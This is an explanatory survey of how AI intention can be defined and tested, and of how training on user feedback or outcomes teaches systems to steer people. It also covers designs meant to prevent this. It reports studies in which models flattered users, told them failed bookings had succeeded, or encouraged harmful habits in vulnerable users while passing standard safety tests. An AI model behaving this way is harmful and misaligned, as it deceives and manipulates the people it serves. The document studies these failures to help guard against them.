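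Ward and colleagues next tested GPT-4, then a leading language model. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him medical attention. The evidence is fairly weak, because a system that only imitated good medical advice, without aiming to influence what the user did, would also answer the two messages differently.

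In a second test, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting. If the user had suggested an apple, it called that a good choice and went back to hinting at bananas. In another version, GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It wrote out a plan to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once it succeeded.

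The third case is unclear. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive into English, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it refused once he had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised the instructions both times, but the added sentence led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful.

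The added sentence confounded the test because it both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. A fairer test would include a message that names the explosive without claiming any knowledge of it. The banana test had such a control, because the apple changed the conversation without achieving the goal. These were all short demonstrations, so they illustrate the method better than they measure how often GPT-4 behaved this way.

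### Tests of newer models

Later work has mostly measured how hard models try to reach a goal that someone has given them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. Their measure is

$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0},$$

where $R$ is the model's average result on a task, $R_0$ is what random choices would achieve and $R_c$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, the model's abilities would allow 17 and it builds 16, it scores 0.5.

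The researchers estimated $R_c$ by testing each part of a task separately. In the tower task, a model can measure each block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10 percent per measurement. The researchers first asked models only to find a block's height and recorded their errors. They then simulated how tall the towers would be if the models measured just as carefully when building. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025.

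Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of full effort. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, and those that scored higher also tended to be more persistent at rebuilding a tower that kept falling down.

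These scores concern only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly, and it could be pursuing that goal very effectively by measuring each block only once. The models are also old by now. But the result is a reason not to infer a system's aims from its abilities, since models with the skill to build a better tower often didn't.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is closer to the adaptation test. It varies a language model agent's environment in ways that should or should not matter to the agent's goal. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals it had to reach as steps towards others. But irrelevant features that looked like goals also affected its behaviour, which should not happen if only expected results guide its choices. The evaluation also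 used probes, which try to read information about the goal from the model's internal activity. This evidence helps when behaviour is ambiguous, because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it.

### Improbable success

An outsider who can't experiment on a system can still look for signs of intention in its record. Bengio and colleagues' statistical sign is reliable success at something that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never achieve. For example, if an adviser that wasn't aiming for sales would use neutral wording, it would sell to at least 60 of 100 customers only about once in 24,000 attempts.

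That figure rules out luck, but it doesn't establish that the adviser aims at sales. The adviser may write urgently because most of the advertisements it learned from were urgent. A fair comparison would be with everything an adviser might do without regard to sales, including writing urgently out of habit. The rock in the pipe has the same problem, since it stops the water every time. Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, has it too. The definition covers anything that reliably ends up in one of a few target states, as a marble in a bowl does from almost any starting point. It also leaves open which part of such a system is the agent and which is its environment.

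Steering can also go unnoticed. A system may aim at something that was likely anyway, as the British did when they encouraged German commanders to expect a landing at Calais. It may aim badly and fail, or steer only on rare, high-stakes occasions. The observer also has to name the outcome in advance, because someone who checks a thousand possible outcomes after the fact should expect to find about one that had a one-in-a-thousand chance, even if the system was aiming at nothing.

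Improbable success is most useful as a reason to investigate further. If an AI adviser's insurance sales are suspiciously high, its operator can tell it that a customer has already bought the insurance and check whether its advice still sounds urgent.

### Harm that a system foresees but does not intend

The definitions can seem too lenient. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still do it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so by the definitions he doesn't intend its destruction. By the same test, someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't intend to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues accept this because they set out to capture only direct intention. Lawyers also recognise indirect intention, which covers side effects that are almost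 certain.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with such cases by measuring blame separately. The blame for an outcome starts from $\delta$, which is how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have. It then shrinks if the alternative was more costly:

$$\text{blame} = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c' - c,\ 0)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are the costs of the action and the alternative, such as effort or danger, and a larger $N$ makes cost less of an excuse. If the agent had several alternatives, the definition uses the one that gives the most blame. Urgent wording raises the chance of worry from 20 to 60 percent, so with equal costs the adviser's blame for worrying a customer is 0.4, whether or not it intended the worry. If neutral wording took extra effort with a cost of 0.1 and $N$ were 1, the blame would be 0.36. The probabilities need not be the agent's own. For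 a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor should have had.

Intent matters for safety because an adviser that uses worry to sell has a reason to find new ways of worrying people if someone removes the original cause, while an adviser that worries them only as a by-product does not. But anyone who wants to limit total worry has to count both the intended and the unintended kind.

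### Which alternatives, and which variables?

Under these definitions, what an agent intends depends on what the agent might have done instead. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both effects. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend comparing an action with a natural default, such as doing nothing, or with what society would expect, and admit that people may disagree about which comparison is right.

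The choice of alternatives can let an adviser's owner hide an intention. Suppose worry drives the sales, but the owner compares the urgent message only with a clumsier one that worries the same customers and makes buying harder. Because the clumsier message already causes the worry, guaranteeing the worry doesn't change how much it sells. It still sells less than the urgent message, so the worry appears unintended. An auditor who suspects that a system uses a particular means should therefore include an alternative that lacks it.

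Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, that person intends the death.

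The adviser example shows that this problem can arise in practice. Suppose the customer's worry accounts for half of the advantage of urgent wording, so that guaranteeing it would raise neutral wording's sales from 40 to 50 percent. In a model with only the wording, the worry and the sale, the 2018 definition implies that the adviser doesn't intend the worry, because guaranteeing the sale alone would make neutral wording do as well as urgent wording, while guaranteeing the worry alone would not. If we add a variable for the customer's belief that there is a deadline, which accounts for the other half, then worry and belief are enough together but not separately. The definition now implies that the adviser intends both, even though the adviser hasn't changed. Leaving one of a system's methods out of the model can therefore make another look accidental. Checking every combination of variables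 quickly becomes impractical, since 20 variables have about a million subsets.

### Systems without a causal model

All of this assumes that the system acts on a reasonably consistent picture of causes and effects. A language model may not have one. It might correctly answer that urgent wording worries people but ignore this when writing a message, or behave as if it had one picture in English and another in French. The question of what such a system intends "in its own model" may have no single answer. The behavioural definition avoids this question but can be too broad, since almost any system that reacts to changes will meet it.

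*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, offers a partial answer. It proves that if a system chooses well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from its choices. The proof blends two versions of the environment in different proportions and finds the blend at which the system switches from one decision to another. In a simple case, the adviser's operator offers it a bonus for neutral wording. If a sale is worth one point and the adviser switches to neutral wording when the bonus reaches 0.2 points, it is acting as if urgent wording raises the chance of a sale by 20 percentage points.

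Ward and colleagues use this result to argue that GPT-4, which adapted fairly well to many kinds of task, had a roughly correct causal model, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet the conditions. The result suggests the problem should shrink as systems improve, because a system that can steer people in many unfamiliar situations must behave as if it had a good causal model. The definitions work least well for a system with a few fixed habits that happen to influence people. Such a system would probably fail if people changed how they respond, but it could do a lot of harm before they did.

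## How training on outcomes teaches a system to steer

AI systems often learn habits that influence people during training. Many developers train on *outcome feedback*, a signal computed from what happened after someone used an output. This makes the system more likely to produce outputs like those that preceded good results, including outputs that got those results by changing what people did. The system can learn these habits even if it starts with no goal or foresight.

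### From accident to policy

Suppose the insurance adviser is new and knows nothing about its customers. Its wording varies at random, and 1 percent of its messages happen to sound urgent. As before, urgent messages sell to 60 percent of customers and neutral ones to 40 percent. After each round, the developer trains the adviser to imitate the messages that led to a sale. If $x$ is the share of urgent messages in one round, the share in the next is

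$$x' = \frac{0.6x}{0.6x + 0.4(1-x)}.$$

The odds of an urgent message grow by half each round, so the share of urgent messages reaches 57 percent after 12 rounds and 97 percent after 20. Nobody told the adviser that urgency sells, and it need not contain any representation of a worried customer. But the urgency is no longer an accident, because the same training would have eliminated urgent messages if they had put customers off. Together, the adviser and its training adapt to their effects as an agent does.

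Meta tried something similar on real users, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users can attach hearts to replies from the company's chatbot, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained the chatbot to score well on this prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained most strongly on this signal got 28 percent more hearts than the version without it. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent.

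Most of the change was in tone, which became more cheerful. But the chatbot also said goodbye more often, with the share of replies containing "bye" rising from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. In some conversations the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who had typed only gibberish or "ok". These goodbyes probably didn't get many hearts. The reward model had learned what tends to accompany a heart, which isn't always what causes one, and training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly.

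### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that only makes predictions can learn to steer in the same way. A *performative prediction* changes the probability of the event it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose an assistant publishes a forecast $p$ that a concert will sell out. A high forecast makes people hurry to buy tickets, so the chance of selling out becomes $q = 0.2 + 0.6p$. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, since that is the only number for which $p = q$. If the developer scores forecasts by their squared error, the expected score is

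$$q(1-q) + (q-p)^2 = 0.2 + 0.2\,p(1-p).$$

| Published forecast | Chance of selling out | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Lower error is better, so the accurate forecast is the worst one the assistant could publish. The first term in the formula measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the truth. Publishing 0 or 1 makes the forecast wrong by 20 percentage points, but it makes the event so much more predictable that the total error falls. A full hall and an empty one also score equally well, so chance may decide which of the two the assistant learns to bring about.

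Whether the assistant learns this depends on how the developer trains it. If the developer refits the forecast to last month's results, a forecast that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.74, 0.64, and 0.59, and ends up at 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues call this end point *performatively stable*, because retraining no longer changes it. If the developer instead tries many forecasts and keeps those with the lowest error, the assistant ends up at 0 or 1, which are *performatively optimal*. Retraining a system on data it has influenced can therefore be fairly harmless, but selecting it for success on outcomes it influences rewards steering.

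Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if, roughly, the predictions don't affect the world too strongly and the penalty for error is curved enough. According to a survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), much of the later work in the field extends this result to more complicated settings, such as several learners retraining at once.

When the forecast has less influence, training rewards milder steering. If the chance of selling out were $0.45 + 0.3p$, the accurate forecast would be 64 percent. Publishing 75 percent would score slightly better (0.225 against 0.230), but the concert would sell out only 67.5 percent of the time. A forecast of 0 or 1 always scores best when changing the forecast moves the chance by more than half as much. Below that threshold, the assistant usually gains by exaggerating, but it gains most from forecasting 0 or 1 only if the accurate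 forecast was already close enough to one of them.

Squared error is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. But this holds only if the forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper and finds it in most work since. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that without the assumption, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Changing the rule helps only in some cases. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that for yes-or-no questions with limited influence, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate. This is impossible for questions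 with more than two possible answers.

### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a system can easily learn to use its influence on future data even when it is rewarded only for its present performance. Developers often assume that such a reward prevents this. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it will later receive. A recommender, for example, has an incentive to make its users' clicks easier to predict. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the system does not act on it.

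In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a point in the next. A learner that gets credit only for the current round should therefore always defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did. The researchers then kept the reward in each round the same but added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Learners that had been cooperating tended to score higher, so the method copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

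A simple method called Q-learning could fail without any population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Its current move was usually the same as its last one, so it credited its current cooperation with points that its earlier cooperation had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders sooner than ordinary training. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests faster and further. But when recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change only among those that were right over 60 percent of the time, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't exploit the opportunity to influence users. The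 researchers tried rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the games but not in the news simulation.

The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it doesn't measure how much real news feeds change them. Its lesson is about what training selects for, and later simulations support it. In a 2023 simulation by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, a recommender learned to polarise users with its early recommendations because its later ones then got more clicks.

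### Sycophancy

Language models face a similar incentive when they learn from human ratings. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with users even when they are wrong, and it often increases during this stage of training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the ideal case, training turns the original probability $\pi_0(y)$ of each reply into

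$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reply's reward and $\beta$ is how hard the developer trains. If a user states a false belief, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. Say the model agrees 20 percent of the time and agreeing replies carry three times the average weight of the others. Its rate of agreement then rises to 43 percent. A model that never agreed in the first place would stay that way, since training of this kind can only strengthen something that already happens.

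Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement. For each of many questions containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. Training on ratings can therefore also make a model more honest, depending on what the raters reward. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button.

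OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good trial results, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

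OpenAI thus relied on users' approval twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the model. The second step works like population-based training with very few learners, and it would have favoured a flattering model even if the training reward had not. The episode is good evidence that these pressures operate on real users. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that the ratings likely contributed.

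### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far such training could go. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. They then trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

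Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and were happier in the rest of the conversation if they did. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit that this second setting is unrealistic.

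The most important experiment used conversations that resembled therapy. At first, every simulated user approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Since few real people would, Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users to 2 percent. Their background information suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users' habits and gave almost everyone else sensible advice. The other 98 percent would not have approved of encouragement, so the model could get the highest score only by telling the two groups apart. When the researchers changed only these character traits in a user, the model's advice changed too. Other differences between the groups worked as well, so the result did not depend on the word "gullible".

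Although no one had asked the model to look for vulnerable people, by then it was steering in a fairly strict sense, because its reply depended on how the person was likely to react.

The remedies did not do well:

- Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data.
- Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about success and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather.
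- Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores of some models that were still harmful.

Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance what would please them. The experiment shows that a model will learn through training to find a susceptible minority if one exists and the conversation reveals who they are. It doesn't show how many real users would reward harmful advice. There is some evidence of a milder problem with real people. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings could make a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

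### Competing for an audience

The therapy experiment linked approval and harm by design, whereas *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) left open whether success would require anything harmful. El and Zou had two small open models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then trained on the winner. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

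The trained models beat the originals by modest margins, from almost nothing to 7.5 percentage points above an even split. In 18 of 20 comparisons, a checking model also detected more false claims, populist language or encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the trained models' outputs. The sharpest increase was in the share of one model's social media posts containing false information, which nearly tripled, but only from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while the other model's posts became more accurate.

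El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, so the trade-off was less neat than the summary suggests. The method behind the sales gain raised deception by 5.7 percent, from 2.3 to 2.4 percent of pitches. One model's misleading pitches increased by more than half while its sales hardly changed, so deception can't have won it many customers. Some of the falsehoods look like by-products of a more vivid style. A pitch for a watch case mentioned "silicone", which was not in the product description, and a post about a bombing changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

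The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. Human participants read pairs of product descriptions and said only which one would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, even though the model had trained on a different audience. This fits the earlier finding that persuasion post-training makes chatbots better at changing real people's opinions.

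### From tricks to plans

All these systems learned from reactions that came almost immediately. Williams and colleagues gave their model credit for one or two messages at a time. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the model did not become noticeably more harmful. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with continued use of the chatbot, which the company cares about more. Users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term results are much harder to predict from individual replies.

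A rough calculation shows why. If one kind of reply raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 40 to 60 percent, about 50 conversations of each kind are enough to distinguish the difference from chance (at twice the standard error). If it raises the chance that the user is still a customer next year from 50 to 50.1 percent, about 2 million of each are needed, which is far too many for an academic experiment but not for the largest chatbots. The short horizons in the evidence may therefore reflect present methods more than the limits of what training on outcomes could teach.

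It is also unclear how well the trained models understand what they are doing. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in some scenarios spread to related ones, and often to quite different settings, so the models had learned more than a few stock phrases. When the researchers asked a model to reason privately in writing before replying, which it had not done during training, it usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This reasoning might be a plan, or an excuse for a reply that training had already made likely. Williams and colleagues leave the question open because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches its answer.

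A better test would be to check whether the model adapts, as Kenton and colleagues propose. Suppose the model learns from the conversation that this gullible user gives bad ratings to anyone who encourages the habit. A model with a fixed response to gullible people would still encourage him, while a model that works out how to get approval would stop.

### Forecasters that learn from real events

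Developers now train language models to forecast real events, scoring them by squared error as in the concert example. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin et al., 2025) trained a small model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 automatically generated ones. The model's average error was 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) cut another model's error by 27 percent. In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026), the trained model searched for its own evidence and scored very slightly better than four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5.

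The Polymarket questions in these projects had already resolved. A forecast made in training can't change a past event, so training gave the models no reward for influence, and they could lower their error only by predicting better. The researchers also carefully hid later news from the models to stop them from cheating.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave up that protection in *FutureWorld*. Every evening their system forecasts the answers to up to 500 questions about the next day. The following evening it looks up what happened, scores the forecasts and updates the model. Forecasts improved over eight days of this training. Each forecast comes before the event, so in principle it could affect what happens. In practice the system stores its forecasts until it can score them, so they don't influence anyone. The model's web searches are its only other contact with the world.

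Publishing the forecasts would give them a way to influence outcomes, though a limited one for most questions. One question is about the next day's highest temperature in Dallas, which no forecast will change. Another is about which words from a list, including "banana", Google will use on its next earnings call. An executive who saw that forecast could easily make it come true or false.

Even then, training would reward weak influence very little. Suppose that moving a forecast from 0 to 100 percent raises the chance of the event by one percentage point, and that the accurate forecast is 30 percent. The best-scoring forecast is then 29.8 percent, which improves the expected score by about 4 millionths, while luck alone makes the score on a single question vary by about 0.18. *FutureWorld* reduces the incentive further by comparing four forecasts of each question with one another during training.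 All four face the same outcome, so a forecast that influenced the outcome would change the other three scores as well as its own. Strong influence, as in the concert example, could still make an extreme forecast score better.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several possible ways a forecaster could come to steer besides being trained through its forecasts' effects. A model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, taking its own influence into account. Competition could select for steering if customers leave forecasting companies whose predictions fail and stay with those whose predictions come true, for whatever reason. Or a model trained only on past events might learn to aim for low error in general, then notice after its release that people act on its forecasts. This last possibility would be the hardest to rule out by inspecting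 the training data, because none of the forecasts in the data could have affected the outcomes.

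## Training a predictor without rewarding its effects

Several designs are meant to keep a forecaster from steering while letting people read and use its answers. They change what the forecaster is rewarded for, so that it has no incentive to choose an answer for its effects.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

A *counterfactual oracle* earns a score only when nobody sees its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a system in which a random event occasionally hides the answer. An automatic process then waits to see what happens and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle gets zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

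$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity the question asks about, $S$ is a proper scoring rule, and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer can't affect $F$, so the oracle scores best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

In the concert example, publishing a forecast $p$ made the chance of selling out $0.2 + 0.6p$, and a forecaster scored on the result did best by publishing 0 or 1. If the chance is 40 percent when nobody publishes a forecast, a counterfactual oracle answers 40 percent. Publishing that answer raises the chance to 44 percent, so the forecast is slightly wrong, but a more extreme forecast would not have improved the oracle's score.

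Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors reacted to its predictions. Its error fell to zero when the predictions were hidden from investors, but not when investors saw them. One company would have made a profit of 6 without a forecast, but made 7.8 after investors saw the network's prediction of 6. The only public forecast that would have come true for that company was 10.5.

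This inaccuracy is an advantage for warnings. If an oracle predicts that a dam will fail and engineers then repair it, the prediction turns out false. An oracle scored on public forecasts would lose points for it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want this kind of self-defeating prediction.

This design needs many questions, though, because only the hidden answers are scored. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, it takes a million questions to get 10,000 scored answers. Someone still has to act on the question when the answer is hidden. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment without having seen the oracle's prediction. The owners must also do without the hidden answers, but Rubi and Johannes expect them to rephrase the question and ask again. The score would then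 come from a world in which people had read a very similar answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids some of these problems by hiding answers only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, but the answers then depend on how accurate that imagined world is.

Other oracles can also defeat the design. Suppose two companies' oracles forecast the same concert, giving probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the public reacts to whichever forecast it sees. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, the second's is still public, so the first should answer $0.2 + 0.6p_2$. For the same reason, the second should answer $0.2 + 0.6p_1$. Both equations hold only when both forecasts are 0.5, which is the self-fulfilling forecast the design was supposed to ignore. That forecast is harmless here, but some questions have several self-fulfilling answers, and Rubi and Johannes warn that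 interacting oracles would in effect search for one of them.

### One question at a time

A *single-question objective* rewards a system only for its current answer. Without this limit, an oracle could answer less accurately now to get easier questions later. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle trying to maximise its total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one trying to minimise its total error would benefit if people stopped asking questions.

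Armstrong and O'Rourke combine this objective with a short list of permitted answers. An oracle that can send only five bits has 32 possible answers, and its owners can check that none is dangerous. Two such oracles together can send 1,024 messages, some of which might be dangerous even though each half is safe. The owners must therefore score the first answer before they ask for the second, which rules out questions whose parts they can't check separately.

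A single-question objective still rewards an answer that makes itself come true, such as a stock forecast that moves the market before it is scored. It also gives an assistant no credit for a clarifying question that would improve its next answer. And developers can't easily confirm that a system has learned to optimize for only one question. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that ordinary training produces such a system, but they know of no way to guarantee it. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some learners that got credit only for the current round still learned to prepare for the next one.

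### Ignoring gains from changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove credit for particular effects instead of all of them. They call part of the world *delicate* if its ideal condition is hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily harm it. A person's political opinions are an example. A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action:

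$$\text{score}(a) = E\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big].$$

Here $U$ is the ordinary reward, $a$ is the action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state of the delicate part under the default action $\bar a$. This objective removes the path from the system's decision through the effect to its reward, and Ward and colleagues showed that a system can intend an effect only if such a path exists.

Suppose the insurance adviser's urgent wording sells only because it worries people. If the developer calculates sales as if only the usual 20 percent of customers were worried, the calculated sales rate for urgent wording is 40 percent, the same as for neutral wording, so the adviser has no reason to use it. But if urgent wording sells because it mentions a deadline, its calculated rate is still 60 percent. The adviser will then use it and worry just as many people as a side effect.

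An agent with a path-specific objective can also earn much less reward, by design. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10 points, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way and earns 1. If the person falls in by accident, the second agent takes the short path too, because its objective removes only the incentive to push.

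Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. The method slowed the change in users' interests without noticeably reducing the recommender's accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. Interests still changed, as they did even with random recommendations, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw.

The method is safe only if the delicate part can withstand unintended influence. If the most interesting articles happen to radicalise readers, a recommender may radicalise them without any incentive to do so. Developers also need a causal model of how recommendations, opinions and clicks affect one another, because over several steps, experiments alone can't show what someone would have clicked if her opinions had developed differently. Someone must also decide which parts of a person the system may try to change.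 Farquhar and colleagues treat opinions as delicate but let the recommender try to increase users' loyalty.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Scientist AI, a more ambitious 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, is meant to keep a highly capable system from acquiring preferences about the world. Its central component, the *Predictor*, is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes the aim as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

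The first step is to rewrite the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue text, including text by people who are lying, flattering or trying to save themselves. In Scientist AI, a process called *contextualization* turns most text into records of who said what. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the society made this claim on its website in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of running code, and proved statements enter the data as facts.

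The Predictor must then explain these records. For each recorded claim, it must consider whether the claim is true and what else could have caused the record, such as the author's motives. A true claim can explain why many unconnected people say the same thing, so Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour explanations based on facts. The Predictor can model liars to explain what they wrote, but training does not reward it for writing as they do.

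Developers train the Predictor to match only the *posterior*, the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a starting set of beliefs and a fixed dataset. The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers never reward a candidate Predictor, or choose it over another version, for the effects of its deployed answers. OpenAI broke both parts of this rule with its flattering update to GPT-4o.

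The Predictor may still learn to forecast its own effects. It treats publishing an answer as an intervention in the world, like the "do" in the definition of foreseeable influence, and can estimate what would follow. Training penalises it for wrong estimates, but not for the events it forecasts.

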